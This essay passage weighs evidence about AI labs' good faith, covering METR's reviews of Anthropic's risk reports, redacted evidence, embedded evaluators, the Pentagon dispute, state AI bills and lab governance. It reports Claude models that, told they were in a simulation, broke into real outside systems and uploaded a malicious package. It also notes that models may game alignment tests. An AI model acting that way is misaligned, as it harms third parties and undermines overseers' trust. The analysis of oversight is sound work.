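In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". A doubling was the threshold in Anthropic's own safety framework. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative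 than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

The public sentence accurately summarised the central estimate but left out the doubt about whether Anthropic had reached its own danger threshold. If a high number had been flattering, the company would probably have rounded 1.97 up. The omission counts against Anthropic's candour, though not heavily, because the private report also leaned towards "not yet".

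Readers know about the difference only because Anthropic showed METR the private version. The company had the right to redact any non-public information from the review, but it let METR publish the criticism. A lab determined to mislead people would have been much less likely to do either.

The third report, published on the same day in November, was METR's own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. They concluded that the models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October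 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

This was alarming for anyone worried about losing control of AI. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors would have liked to hear that it was improving its models twice as fast as before. So letting METR publish the figure is weaker evidence of Anthropic's good faith than letting METR criticise the August report.

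### Why criticism tells more than praise

An observer usually can't see how much control a lab has over its reviewer. Suppose the observer gives equal odds to METR publishing what it wants and to Anthropic quietly managing the process. A free reviewer might criticise a risk report 40% of the time, and a managed one only 2%. A favourable review would then lower the observer's probability that METR is free from 0.5 to 0.38, because managed reviewers give favourable reviews more often. A critical review would raise it to 0.95.

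A reviewer's praise is more believable when the reviewer has also criticized the lab. Before May 2026, METR's agreement that Anthropic's models posed little risk could have come from a reviewer that always agreed. After METR publicly said that Anthropic's argument did not hold up, METR's November finding that the risk in July had been low deserved more trust.

The publication of a critical review is also evidence about the lab, apart from the criticism itself. The May review is mild evidence against the quality of Anthropic's analysis, but Anthropic's later conduct counts in its favour. A lab that wanted only endorsements would have been tempted to find a friendlier reviewer. By August Anthropic was instead giving METR extensive internal data, and by October it had given desks to METR staff.

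A cynic can reply that mild criticism helps a lab by making the reviewer look independent. The reply has some force, because even METR's critical review in November agreed with Anthropic that the risk had been low. Nobody yet knows how Anthropic would respond to a finding that one of its models was too dangerous to keep running.

### A conclusion without its evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to state that they depended on redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

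Anthropic's reason is plausible. The best evidence of how a company doubled its pace would probably also help a competitor do the same, which a lab that fears a race shouldn't want. But a lab that only wanted to protect its lead would have cut the same passages. The redactions are therefore weak evidence of whether a lab is sincere, though they do make the inspection a less effective check.

METR writes that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", whereas the terms Anthropic announced in October limit redactions to set categories. The assessment began two months before that announcement, so older terms may have applied. METR's next report from inside the company should show whether the categories make any difference.

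A committee of the British House of Commons tried to obtain the missing material, and its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. A week later the company refused to supply either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White, who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, said in the reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

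Parliamentary committees publish much of what they receive, so handing over the full text would have been a commercial risk. Anthropic could instead have let a second group of experts read the unredacted report under a non-disclosure agreement and say whether they would have reached the same conclusion as METR. It already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. A second opinion would have revealed nothing to competitors, and it would have been useful because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

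Brundage's idea of neutral auditors who vouch for a claim without publishing the evidence works best for simple facts, such as whether OpenAI held its largest training run. The safety researcher Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why it works less well for assessing danger. Companies rarely make precise claims about loss of control that anyone could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to game them. An inspector who says the risk is low is therefore offering a judgement. Cotra wants the evidence to be public because other experts can't properly challenge that judgement without seeing it.

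Her argument applies less strongly to good faith than to safety. METR can't prove that Anthropic's models are safe, but it can compare a private document with a public one and report that they differ. It did this in August's case, and readers needed only two short passages to follow the point.

### Inspectors who have to be invited

Voluntary inspection covers only labs that agree to it, and those labs probably have less to hide than the ones that don't. A less obvious problem with the Frontier Risk Report is that METR had promised any company could leave silently. All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth declined, left halfway through, or was never invited. If eight labs had started and four had left after seeing worrying drafts, the public would have read only about the better half of the group and assumed it represented the industry.

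METR also wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and its decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Most careful reviewers would leave out claims they couldn't defend, but a reviewer who needs access again next year may judge more claims hard to defend.

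The harshest critic of the arrangement at Anthropic is the blogger Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. Gyges was responding to an essay in which Dario Amodei called on every leading lab to admit embedded evaluators, said Anthropic would do so unilaterally, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges objected that METR is too small for the task, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges wrote that METR itself would probably have to step aside under the independence standards for accountants because of conflicts of interest.

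METR does lack the authority of a bank supervisor. A bank can't send its supervisors home, and they can order changes, whereas METR can only publish. Until some government gives evaluators similar powers, the bank comparison makes the oversight of Anthropic sound stronger than it is. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. If the proposal would prevent labs from dismissing evaluators, that would be good evidence that Anthropic meant the comparison seriously.

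Two and a half people can't examine everything at a company with thousands of employees, but they don't need to if the company can't predict where they will look. Similarly, a tax office that audits only some returns still makes people more honest about the rest.

The objection about friendship is harder to assess. METR takes no payment from the labs, although they give it free use of their models. It is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing one company's goodwill would not bankrupt it. Its criticism in May and November also suggests that its staff are willing to embarrass their friends. Social ties might still influence which questions they think to ask. A group that shares Anthropic's view of the world could miss problems that a stranger would notice immediately, which is a good reason to have more than one inspector.

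That makes another of Anthropic's decisions look worse. The company reportedly refused to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute has its own experts and public funding, and it doesn't need to share a research centre with lab staff. There may have been an innocent reason, such as a tight schedule or a security dispute, and one refusal doesn't show a policy of keeping governments out. White's letter to the Commons committee says that Anthropic greatly values its work with the institute and looks forward to continuing it.

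Still, a lab that admits one inspector and turns away another is choosing who judges it, so the public should give it less credit for admitting the first. The refusal would count less against Anthropic if it explained the decision publicly, and more if the institute were again unable to test the next model in time. The difference in treatment also weakens the claim that Anthropic wants bank-style supervision, since banks don't choose their supervisors.

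### Failures that labs report themselves

Some bad news about labs comes from the labs themselves. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code.

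A lab deserves more credit for such a disclosure if nobody outside knew about the incident. In that case, perhaps 70% of sincere labs and 20% of insincere ones would report it, so reporting it would multiply the odds that the lab is sincere by 3.5. If a victim was about to go public, 95% of sincere labs and 90% of insincere ones might report it, so the disclosure would barely change those odds. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident was closer to the second case, since Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days earlier.

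Anthropic's disclosures fall somewhere between the two. The organisations whose systems the models entered could have found traces, and anyone could have examined the malicious package while it was public. Tracing either back to Claude would have been harder. The first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, when journalists were asking whether other labs had similar problems and every lab had a reason to search its own records, so staying silent was becoming risky. OpenAI's disclosure also made it less embarrassing for Anthropic to admit its own incidents. By September Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, so by then an admission did little to distinguish a lab from its rivals.

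Anthropic could strengthen this evidence by publishing a timeline for each incident showing when its staff noticed the intrusion, when they told the victim, and whether the victim already knew. If Anthropic told organisations that had noticed nothing, it disclosed intrusions it could probably have kept secret.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents may be better evidence of good faith than its disclosure of them. It could have blamed only the configuration error, since the models had been told that nothing around them was real. Instead it judged the models' behaviour misaligned, saying they had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. For a company, admitting this about its main product is worse than admitting a configuration error, and outsiders without the records could hardly have forced Anthropic to do it.

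Anthropic also reported finding no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Readers have mainly the company's word for this, and reassuring conclusions of this kind most need an outside check. British government testers reported an incident that is not among the four, which suggests that a lab's own list may be incomplete and that the institute Anthropic reportedly turned away would have been useful.

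Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would report incidents themselves. If METR's staff can see what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, Anthropic would have to hide another break-in from people who work inside the company and whose report it has promised not to block.

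## Losing contracts and backing binding laws

Anthropic agreed to the terms on which METR's staff work in its offices, and OpenAI decided how long its own pause would last. A lab has less control over the consequences when it defies a government or asks legislators to bind it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Defense Department, and the government then made the refusal expensive. Labs also support or oppose AI bills, which could impose burdens that legislators and regulators decide.

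### What Anthropic refused and what it had already accepted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the negotiations, in which Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

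The military's terms were already looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The two remaining bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different kind of reason for each ban. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to control them. He had offered to work with the Department to make it more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture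 of anyone's life. He supported lawful intelligence work against foreign targets.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

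### What the refusal cost

The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. The Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

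| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Suspended the government's measures on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech | 25 September: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Axios expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

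The second case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it. Even if Anthropic won completely, the military would not have to buy Claude, because Judge Lin accepted that the Department could choose its own suppliers.

Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It told the district court only that it expected to lose billions in 2026 revenue if all the measures stood, including at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. Anthropic had a reason to estimate its losses generously because it was suing over them, and the March injunction limited the damage. The losses described in the ruling are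 smaller. For example, one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

On 5 March, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. This is compatible with the forecast of billions, because he was describing the narrow letter Anthropic had received, whereas the forecast assumed that Hegseth's much wider ban would stand. But each account suited its audience, so neither is a reliable measure of the loss. In April, the appeals judges called the financial risk "relatively contained".

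Anthropic also gained popularity and praise. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, ahead of ChatGPT, according to Lightsource. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called the company's statement "a beautiful act of integrity and principle" (Fortune, 2026).

As with the first Claude, Anthropic's sincerity should be judged by the loss it expected when it decided. It had heard Hegseth's threats two days earlier, so it knew it would probably lose its military contracts and might lose much more. It may have hoped that he was bluffing, since the government had never applied the label to an American company, or that a court would step in. Even so, Anthropic risked more than OpenAI did by withholding GPT-2 or any company did by signing a White House pledge.

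### A principle or a retreat

Anthropic's refusal is easier to interpret because other labs faced similar demands. Hegseth told Anthropic that many of the Department's other vendors had never raised such concerns, and Fortune reported that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to Pentagon contracts. OpenAI announced its new deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, although it had accepted the wording about lawful purposes. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

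If OpenAI's protections do bind the Department, Anthropic may have suffered heavy losses over a difference in wording. OpenAI published only parts of its contract, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the protections are binding. OpenAI's acceptance therefore counts less against it than Anthropic's refusal counts in Anthropic's favour.

According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), defence officials believed Amodei was appealing to his own employees, some of whom were upset about revelations concerning Venezuela, and to engineers at rival companies. The theory is plausible, because labs compete fiercely for researchers, and employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. A cynical lab might have calculated that losing the Pentagon as a customer was better than losing its staff. This possible motive weakens both Anthropic's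 actions and OpenAI's pause as evidence of good faith, but it should weaken Anthropic's less, because Anthropic was risking much more than OpenAI gave up in two weeks.

The officials also thought Amodei should have refused more quietly. Judge Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic mainly for criticising it in public. The appeals judges rejected that claim and thought the refusal itself made the designation reasonable. If Lin is right, Anthropic could probably have kept its two restrictions and faced milder consequences by saying less. But speaking out also brought Anthropic the praise.

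Other critics think Anthropic had already conceded too much. A commenter on *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* objected to safety researchers praising Amodei for standing up for his principles. According to the commenter, Anthropic's earlier terms barred the military from using Claude for disinformation campaigns, such as one to sway European elections, but the terms it offered in the negotiations would have allowed them. Judge Lin's account of the facts confirms that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but does not mention disinformation.

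Anthropic may have acted on principle even though it gave up some restrictions, if it conceded only until it reached the ones it would not drop. Its choice of which restrictions to keep is less clear evidence of principle. Few American voters want their government to spy on them or let unreliable machines decide whom to kill, and bans on these have much more support at home than a ban on deceiving foreigners. A lab that cared mostly about its image might well have kept the same two restrictions as a lab that considered them the most important. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the old terms and the ones it offered, with its reason for dropping each restriction.

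### How far the refusal bears on catastrophic risk

The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to uphold some of its stated principles, but much weaker evidence that its leaders believe what they say about AI escaping human control. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense could still refuse to help a government spy on its citizens. The objection to autonomous weapons is more closely related to AI accidents, because it concerns unreliable AI making lethal decisions. But a weapon that misidentifies a target is dangerous for much more ordinary reasons than a system that escapes its makers' control.

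Refusing such a demand can be much stronger evidence that a lab is willing to accept losses for its principles than that its leaders sincerely fear a catastrophe. Suppose 50% of labs willing to accept such losses would refuse, compared with 10% of other labs. An observer who starts at even odds should then raise the probability that Anthropic is willing to accept them from 0.5 to 0.83. Suppose also that 35% of labs whose leaders sincerely fear a catastrophe would refuse, compared with 25% of other labs. The probability that Anthropic's leaders sincerely fear one then rises only from 0.5 to 0.58.

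Anthropic's other decision that week is a reason for treating the two questions separately. On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without the old promise to pause. Anthropic was willing to lose government business over surveillance and weapons, but not to fall behind its competitors over catastrophic risk. It believed that pausing while others continued would do no good, an argument that didn't apply to refusing the Pentagon's terms. Still, the refusal doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a similar loss to prevent an accident.

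How much the refusal matters also depends on which dangers people consider most important. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers, including AI systems that militaries already use to kill people. Someone with her priorities should care more about the terms of a military contract than about a lab's essays on superintelligence, and may be more troubled by what Anthropic agreed to. Advocates of a halt also have little reason to be impressed. Amodei's statement refusing Hegseth's demand opens with the "existential importance" of using AI to defeat America's adversaries, which they regard as an argument for racing.

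### What the labs said about three state bills

Amodei's leaked memo also blamed the government's hostility partly on Anthropic's support for AI regulation. If he was right, the company was already suffering for its position on laws that had not passed. Usually, however, a company gives up little by endorsing a law, and how much it gives up depends on timing.

Suppose a law would cost a lab $100 million. If the bill is almost certain to fail and the lab's endorsement raises its chance of passing from 1% to 2%, the endorsement has an expected cost of $1 million. The expected cost is the same if the bill is almost certain to pass and the endorsement raises its chance from 97% to 98%. But if the outcome is uncertain and the endorsement raises the chance from 40% to 55%, the expected cost is $15 million. An insincere lab would therefore prefer to endorse bills that are almost certain to fail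 or almost certain to pass.

The largest labs had a chance to take a position on three state bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, with penalties if a model caused a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

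| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious approval | Endorsed it five days before the final vote | Took no official position while a co-founder criticised it; welcomed it after signing |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead; welcomed it after signing | Welcomed it after signing |
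| Google | Opposed it | Left most of the public argument to trade groups, which opposed it | Left most of the public argument to trade groups, which opposed it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it; called it a positive step after signing | The AI Alliance, which Meta helped to found, campaigned against it |

Anthropic's best evidence of good faith here is its letter to Newsom about SB 1047, dated 21 August 2024. The legislature had not yet held its final votes and nobody knew what Newsom would do, so the letter could have made a difference. But Amodei wrote only that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that he was not certain of this. By then, legislators had made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, including removing the state's power to sue over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the bill more plainly a few days later.

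OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the same day Anthropic wrote its letter, arguing that rules about national security should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Many people with no stake in a lab also opposed the bill, so opposition alone is weak evidence of bad faith. OpenAI's position looks worse given Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, when he suggested that a government agency should license the most capable models. Such licensing would have been far more intrusive than SB 1047. A sincere lab could object to regulation by a single state, but it would probably then campaign hard for an equivalent federal law.

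Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote, while OpenAI and Meta said nothing favourable about it until Newsom had signed it. This difference counts only slightly in Anthropic's favour, because the law would not add much to its costs. As Anthropic acknowledged, the bill formalised practices that Anthropic and other leading labs already followed.

The company did less well over RAISE. After the New York legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whom Samin criticised, wrote on X that it might impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical breaches, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. This was misleading, because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their most advanced models. Andrew Gounardes, one of its sponsors, told TechCrunch that the criticism missed the mark. Clark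 also thought the bill's definition of a safety incident was too broad for a 72-hour reporting deadline. That complaint is reasonable, since a company that has to report quickly under a vague rule may send officials too many trivial reports.

Hochul later rewrote much of RAISE to follow SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Both Anthropic and OpenAI praised the revised law, according to The New York Times. By then the law was certain and its terms were milder, so an insincere lab would have praised it too.

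### Asking Washington for rules

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and for independent tests of powerful models before release. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Both companies were preparing to sell shares. Trump had rejected the need for new AI regulation and called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", so there was little risk to the companies that he would soon grant their request.

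Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years, which makes it less likely that the share sale was the reason. But a general request commits a lab to very little. Two federal bills gave the labs something more specific to support or oppose. The AI Kill Switch Act concerns the power to shut down a dangerous model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, as Reason reported.

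Opposing a ban on superintelligence reveals almost nothing about a lab's good faith, because a lab that sincerely thinks it can build superintelligence safely would oppose the ban, and so would a lab that cares only about profit. A lab that has told the United Nations that dangerous models threaten humanity would have a harder time explaining why it opposes any power to shut one down. It might still have good reasons to reject a particular draft, for example if officials could use the power against a company they disliked, which is a serious concern after Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic. A sincere lab with that concern could propose requiring a court to approve each shutdown.

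### What labs say in private and where the money goes

Public support for regulation is weak evidence of good faith if a lab works against regulation in private. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for AI rules, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken their planned AI law. It had argued, for example, that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk. That position is defensible, but OpenAI had not made it publicly. Samin's charge that an Anthropic co-founder privately lobbied a congressman to override state AI laws deserves much less weight, because its source is unnamed.

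Lobbying disclosure laws help only a little. Federal filings for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying, compared with roughly $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also spent far more than either, but Meta and Alphabet lobby on advertising, competition and children's safety as well as AI. California requires companies to list the bills they lobbied on but not what they spent on each, and none of these filings shows what a lobbyist asked for. A lab could fix this by publishing every amendment it requests at the time it requests it. Few labs whose private position differs from their public one would agree to do so.

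Spending on elections is easier to interpret, because the groups receiving the money are open about which candidates they support.

| Donor | Amount | Group and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife | $25 million by the end of 2025 | Leading the Future, which opposes strict state rules on AI |
| Meta | $65 million, according to The New York Times in February 2026 | Its own groups, which support state candidates friendly to the industry |
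| Anthropic | $20 million in February 2026 | Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards |

Leading the Future, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also funds, first targeted Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who was the sponsor of RAISE in the New York Assembly. The Brockmans gave their own money, so the funding is stronger evidence about OpenAI's president than about the company, though it is still awkward for a lab that says it wants regulation.

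Meta has said much less than the other labs about AI threatening humanity, and it openly considers strict rules a mistake, so its spending to prevent them is more consistent with its public statements. People who fear AI may consider Meta more dangerous because of this position, but its donations are not evidence that it is misleading anyone.

Anthropic's donation is moderate evidence of good faith because it helps people who want to regulate Anthropic and it angered a government that was also a customer. But the donation was small for the company, at less than 0.1% of the $30 billion it announced the same day that it had raised from investors.

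### Rules that burden somebody else

Sceptics offer regulatory capture as another explanation for why a lab would ask for regulation. Capture occurs when an industry, or a few companies in it, gets regulators to serve its interests rather than the public's. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of this. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that capture was the normal outcome of regulation, since established companies gain from rules that keep newcomers out.

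One simple test of the charge is whether a rule binds the company supporting it more than that company's competitors. By that standard, Anthropic's support for tight controls on chip exports is poor evidence of good faith, because the controls hurt Chinese labs and American chipmakers while Anthropic gives up almost nothing. They may still be good policy, but a company interested only in beating its rivals would support them too. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is right, that is a real sacrifice, though the refusal also kept a good product away from competitors.

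Anthropic's support for SB 53 is better evidence of good faith. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Anthropic but not most start-ups. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic backed the law to crush small competitors. Among the covered companies, however, the law required the largest changes from those that had published least. Anthropic had already published a good deal, so complying probably added less to its costs than to those of several rivals.

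The same law can also burden smaller companies more, relative to their revenue. If compliance costs every covered company $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.01% of it, while one with $500 million pays 1%. A lab that wanted to avoid suspicion could ask for duties that grow with the amount of computing power a company uses.

The test misses a second kind of capture, in which a lab helps write rules that every lab can easily meet, to head off stricter ones. OpenAI's request that California accept compliance with federal or European arrangements might have had that effect, although companies also have an honest reason to dislike overlapping rules. So one should also ask whether a rule would make its supporter do anything it doesn't already do. Mandatory independent testing would pass if the testers could delay a release, but not if each lab could choose its own testers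 and ignore their findings.

A rule that benefits a lab may also protect the public, so legislators should judge it by its effects. The lab's motive matters only to people deciding how far to trust the lab.

### When the law requires it

Once a law compels every lab to do something, doing it is only weak evidence of good faith. Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, perhaps 60% of sincere labs and 30% of insincere ones would have published a safety framework, so publishing one would have doubled the odds that a lab was sincere. Now that labs can be fined for not publishing, perhaps 99% of sincere labs and 97% of insincere ones will do it, and a framework barely changes the odds. Not publishing becomes stronger evidence of insincerity. On the same figures, it would have lowered an observer's probability of sincerity from 0.5 to 0.36 before the law, and would lower it to 0.25 now.

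A lab's support for a law that requires what it already does voluntarily is some evidence of good faith, because the lab is giving up a way of looking better than its rivals. A lab that valued its precautions mainly as advertising would prefer them to stay voluntary, unless it expected the law to cost its rivals more than the lost advertising was worth.

Compulsion can also excuse a lab's actions. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act to take Claude without the two restrictions, Anthropic's compliance would not have been evidence that it had abandoned its principles. Outsiders would have had to judge it by the choices it still had, such as whether to challenge the order in court.

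Labs can still provide evidence of good faith by doing more than the law requires. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, so a prompt report will be little evidence of good faith. Stronger evidence would be reporting a near miss that the law does not cover, or letting an outside evaluator check the lab's records for incidents it had failed to report.

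## Insiders who can object: boards, trusts and employees

Directors and employees usually know about a near miss before any outside evaluator does. Directors can vote to remove the chief executive or block a release, and employees can warn the public. A lab that gives insiders this freedom constrains its leaders, who then risk their jobs or reputations if they break their word. But outsiders can't tell whether insiders are really free to object until one of them does.

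### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's business was controlled by a non-profit whose directors were supposed to put the mission ahead of investors. That June, Altman told a Bloomberg conference that no one person should be trusted with the technology. The board could fire him, he said, and "I think that's important." On 17 November the board fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

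Gioino (2026) recounts in *Harvard Law* that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left the board, although Sutskever had changed sides and signed the employees' letter.

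*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later found that OpenAI's board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, in March 2024. Distrust and concern about safety are harder to separate than the summary implied, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what they are told about it. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that she and her colleagues had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

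Altman's dismissal is good evidence that the directors took their duty seriously. His return is weaker evidence about his own good faith, since a sincere chief executive who thought the board was wrong might also have fought to come back. The clearest lesson is that the board had the legal power to remove Altman, but employees and investors could make using it ruinous. He had therefore risked less than he appeared to when he praised the board's power, and other labs should get less credit for similar boards than they would have before November 2023.

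### What the restructuring left to OpenAI's non-profit

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

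OpenAI would find these terms harder to drop than a promise in its own safety framework, because it agreed to them with a state official. But they are weak evidence of good faith, because OpenAI needed the attorney general not to oppose the restructuring. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of selling shares, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask to modify the agreement.

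Nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. Fried thinks these directors are as free to defy investors as their predecessors were in 2023, but he notes that Altman selected them, and he expects nothing drastic from them soon. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that people who hold both roles would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

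Two appointments partly address her concern. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and has long warned that people might lose control of AI. A lab that wanted a board that wouldn't object would have been less likely to choose him, so his appointment is modest evidence of good faith.

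Altman or someone he designates still makes the first decision about whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee intervenes only if it chooses to. OpenAI could show how that works by publishing what the committee asked for before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and whether any member dissented. A launch delayed by the committee against management's wishes would be better evidence than the memorandum's wording.

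### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Fried contrasts Anthropic, which chose its unusual structure, with OpenAI, whose structure grew out of its non-profit origins. He says a body like Anthropic's trust can slow a company down. He and Idan Reiter note in their paper that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, adopted anything similar when they founded their own companies. Creating the trust is therefore some evidence of good faith, but how much depends on what the trust can do.

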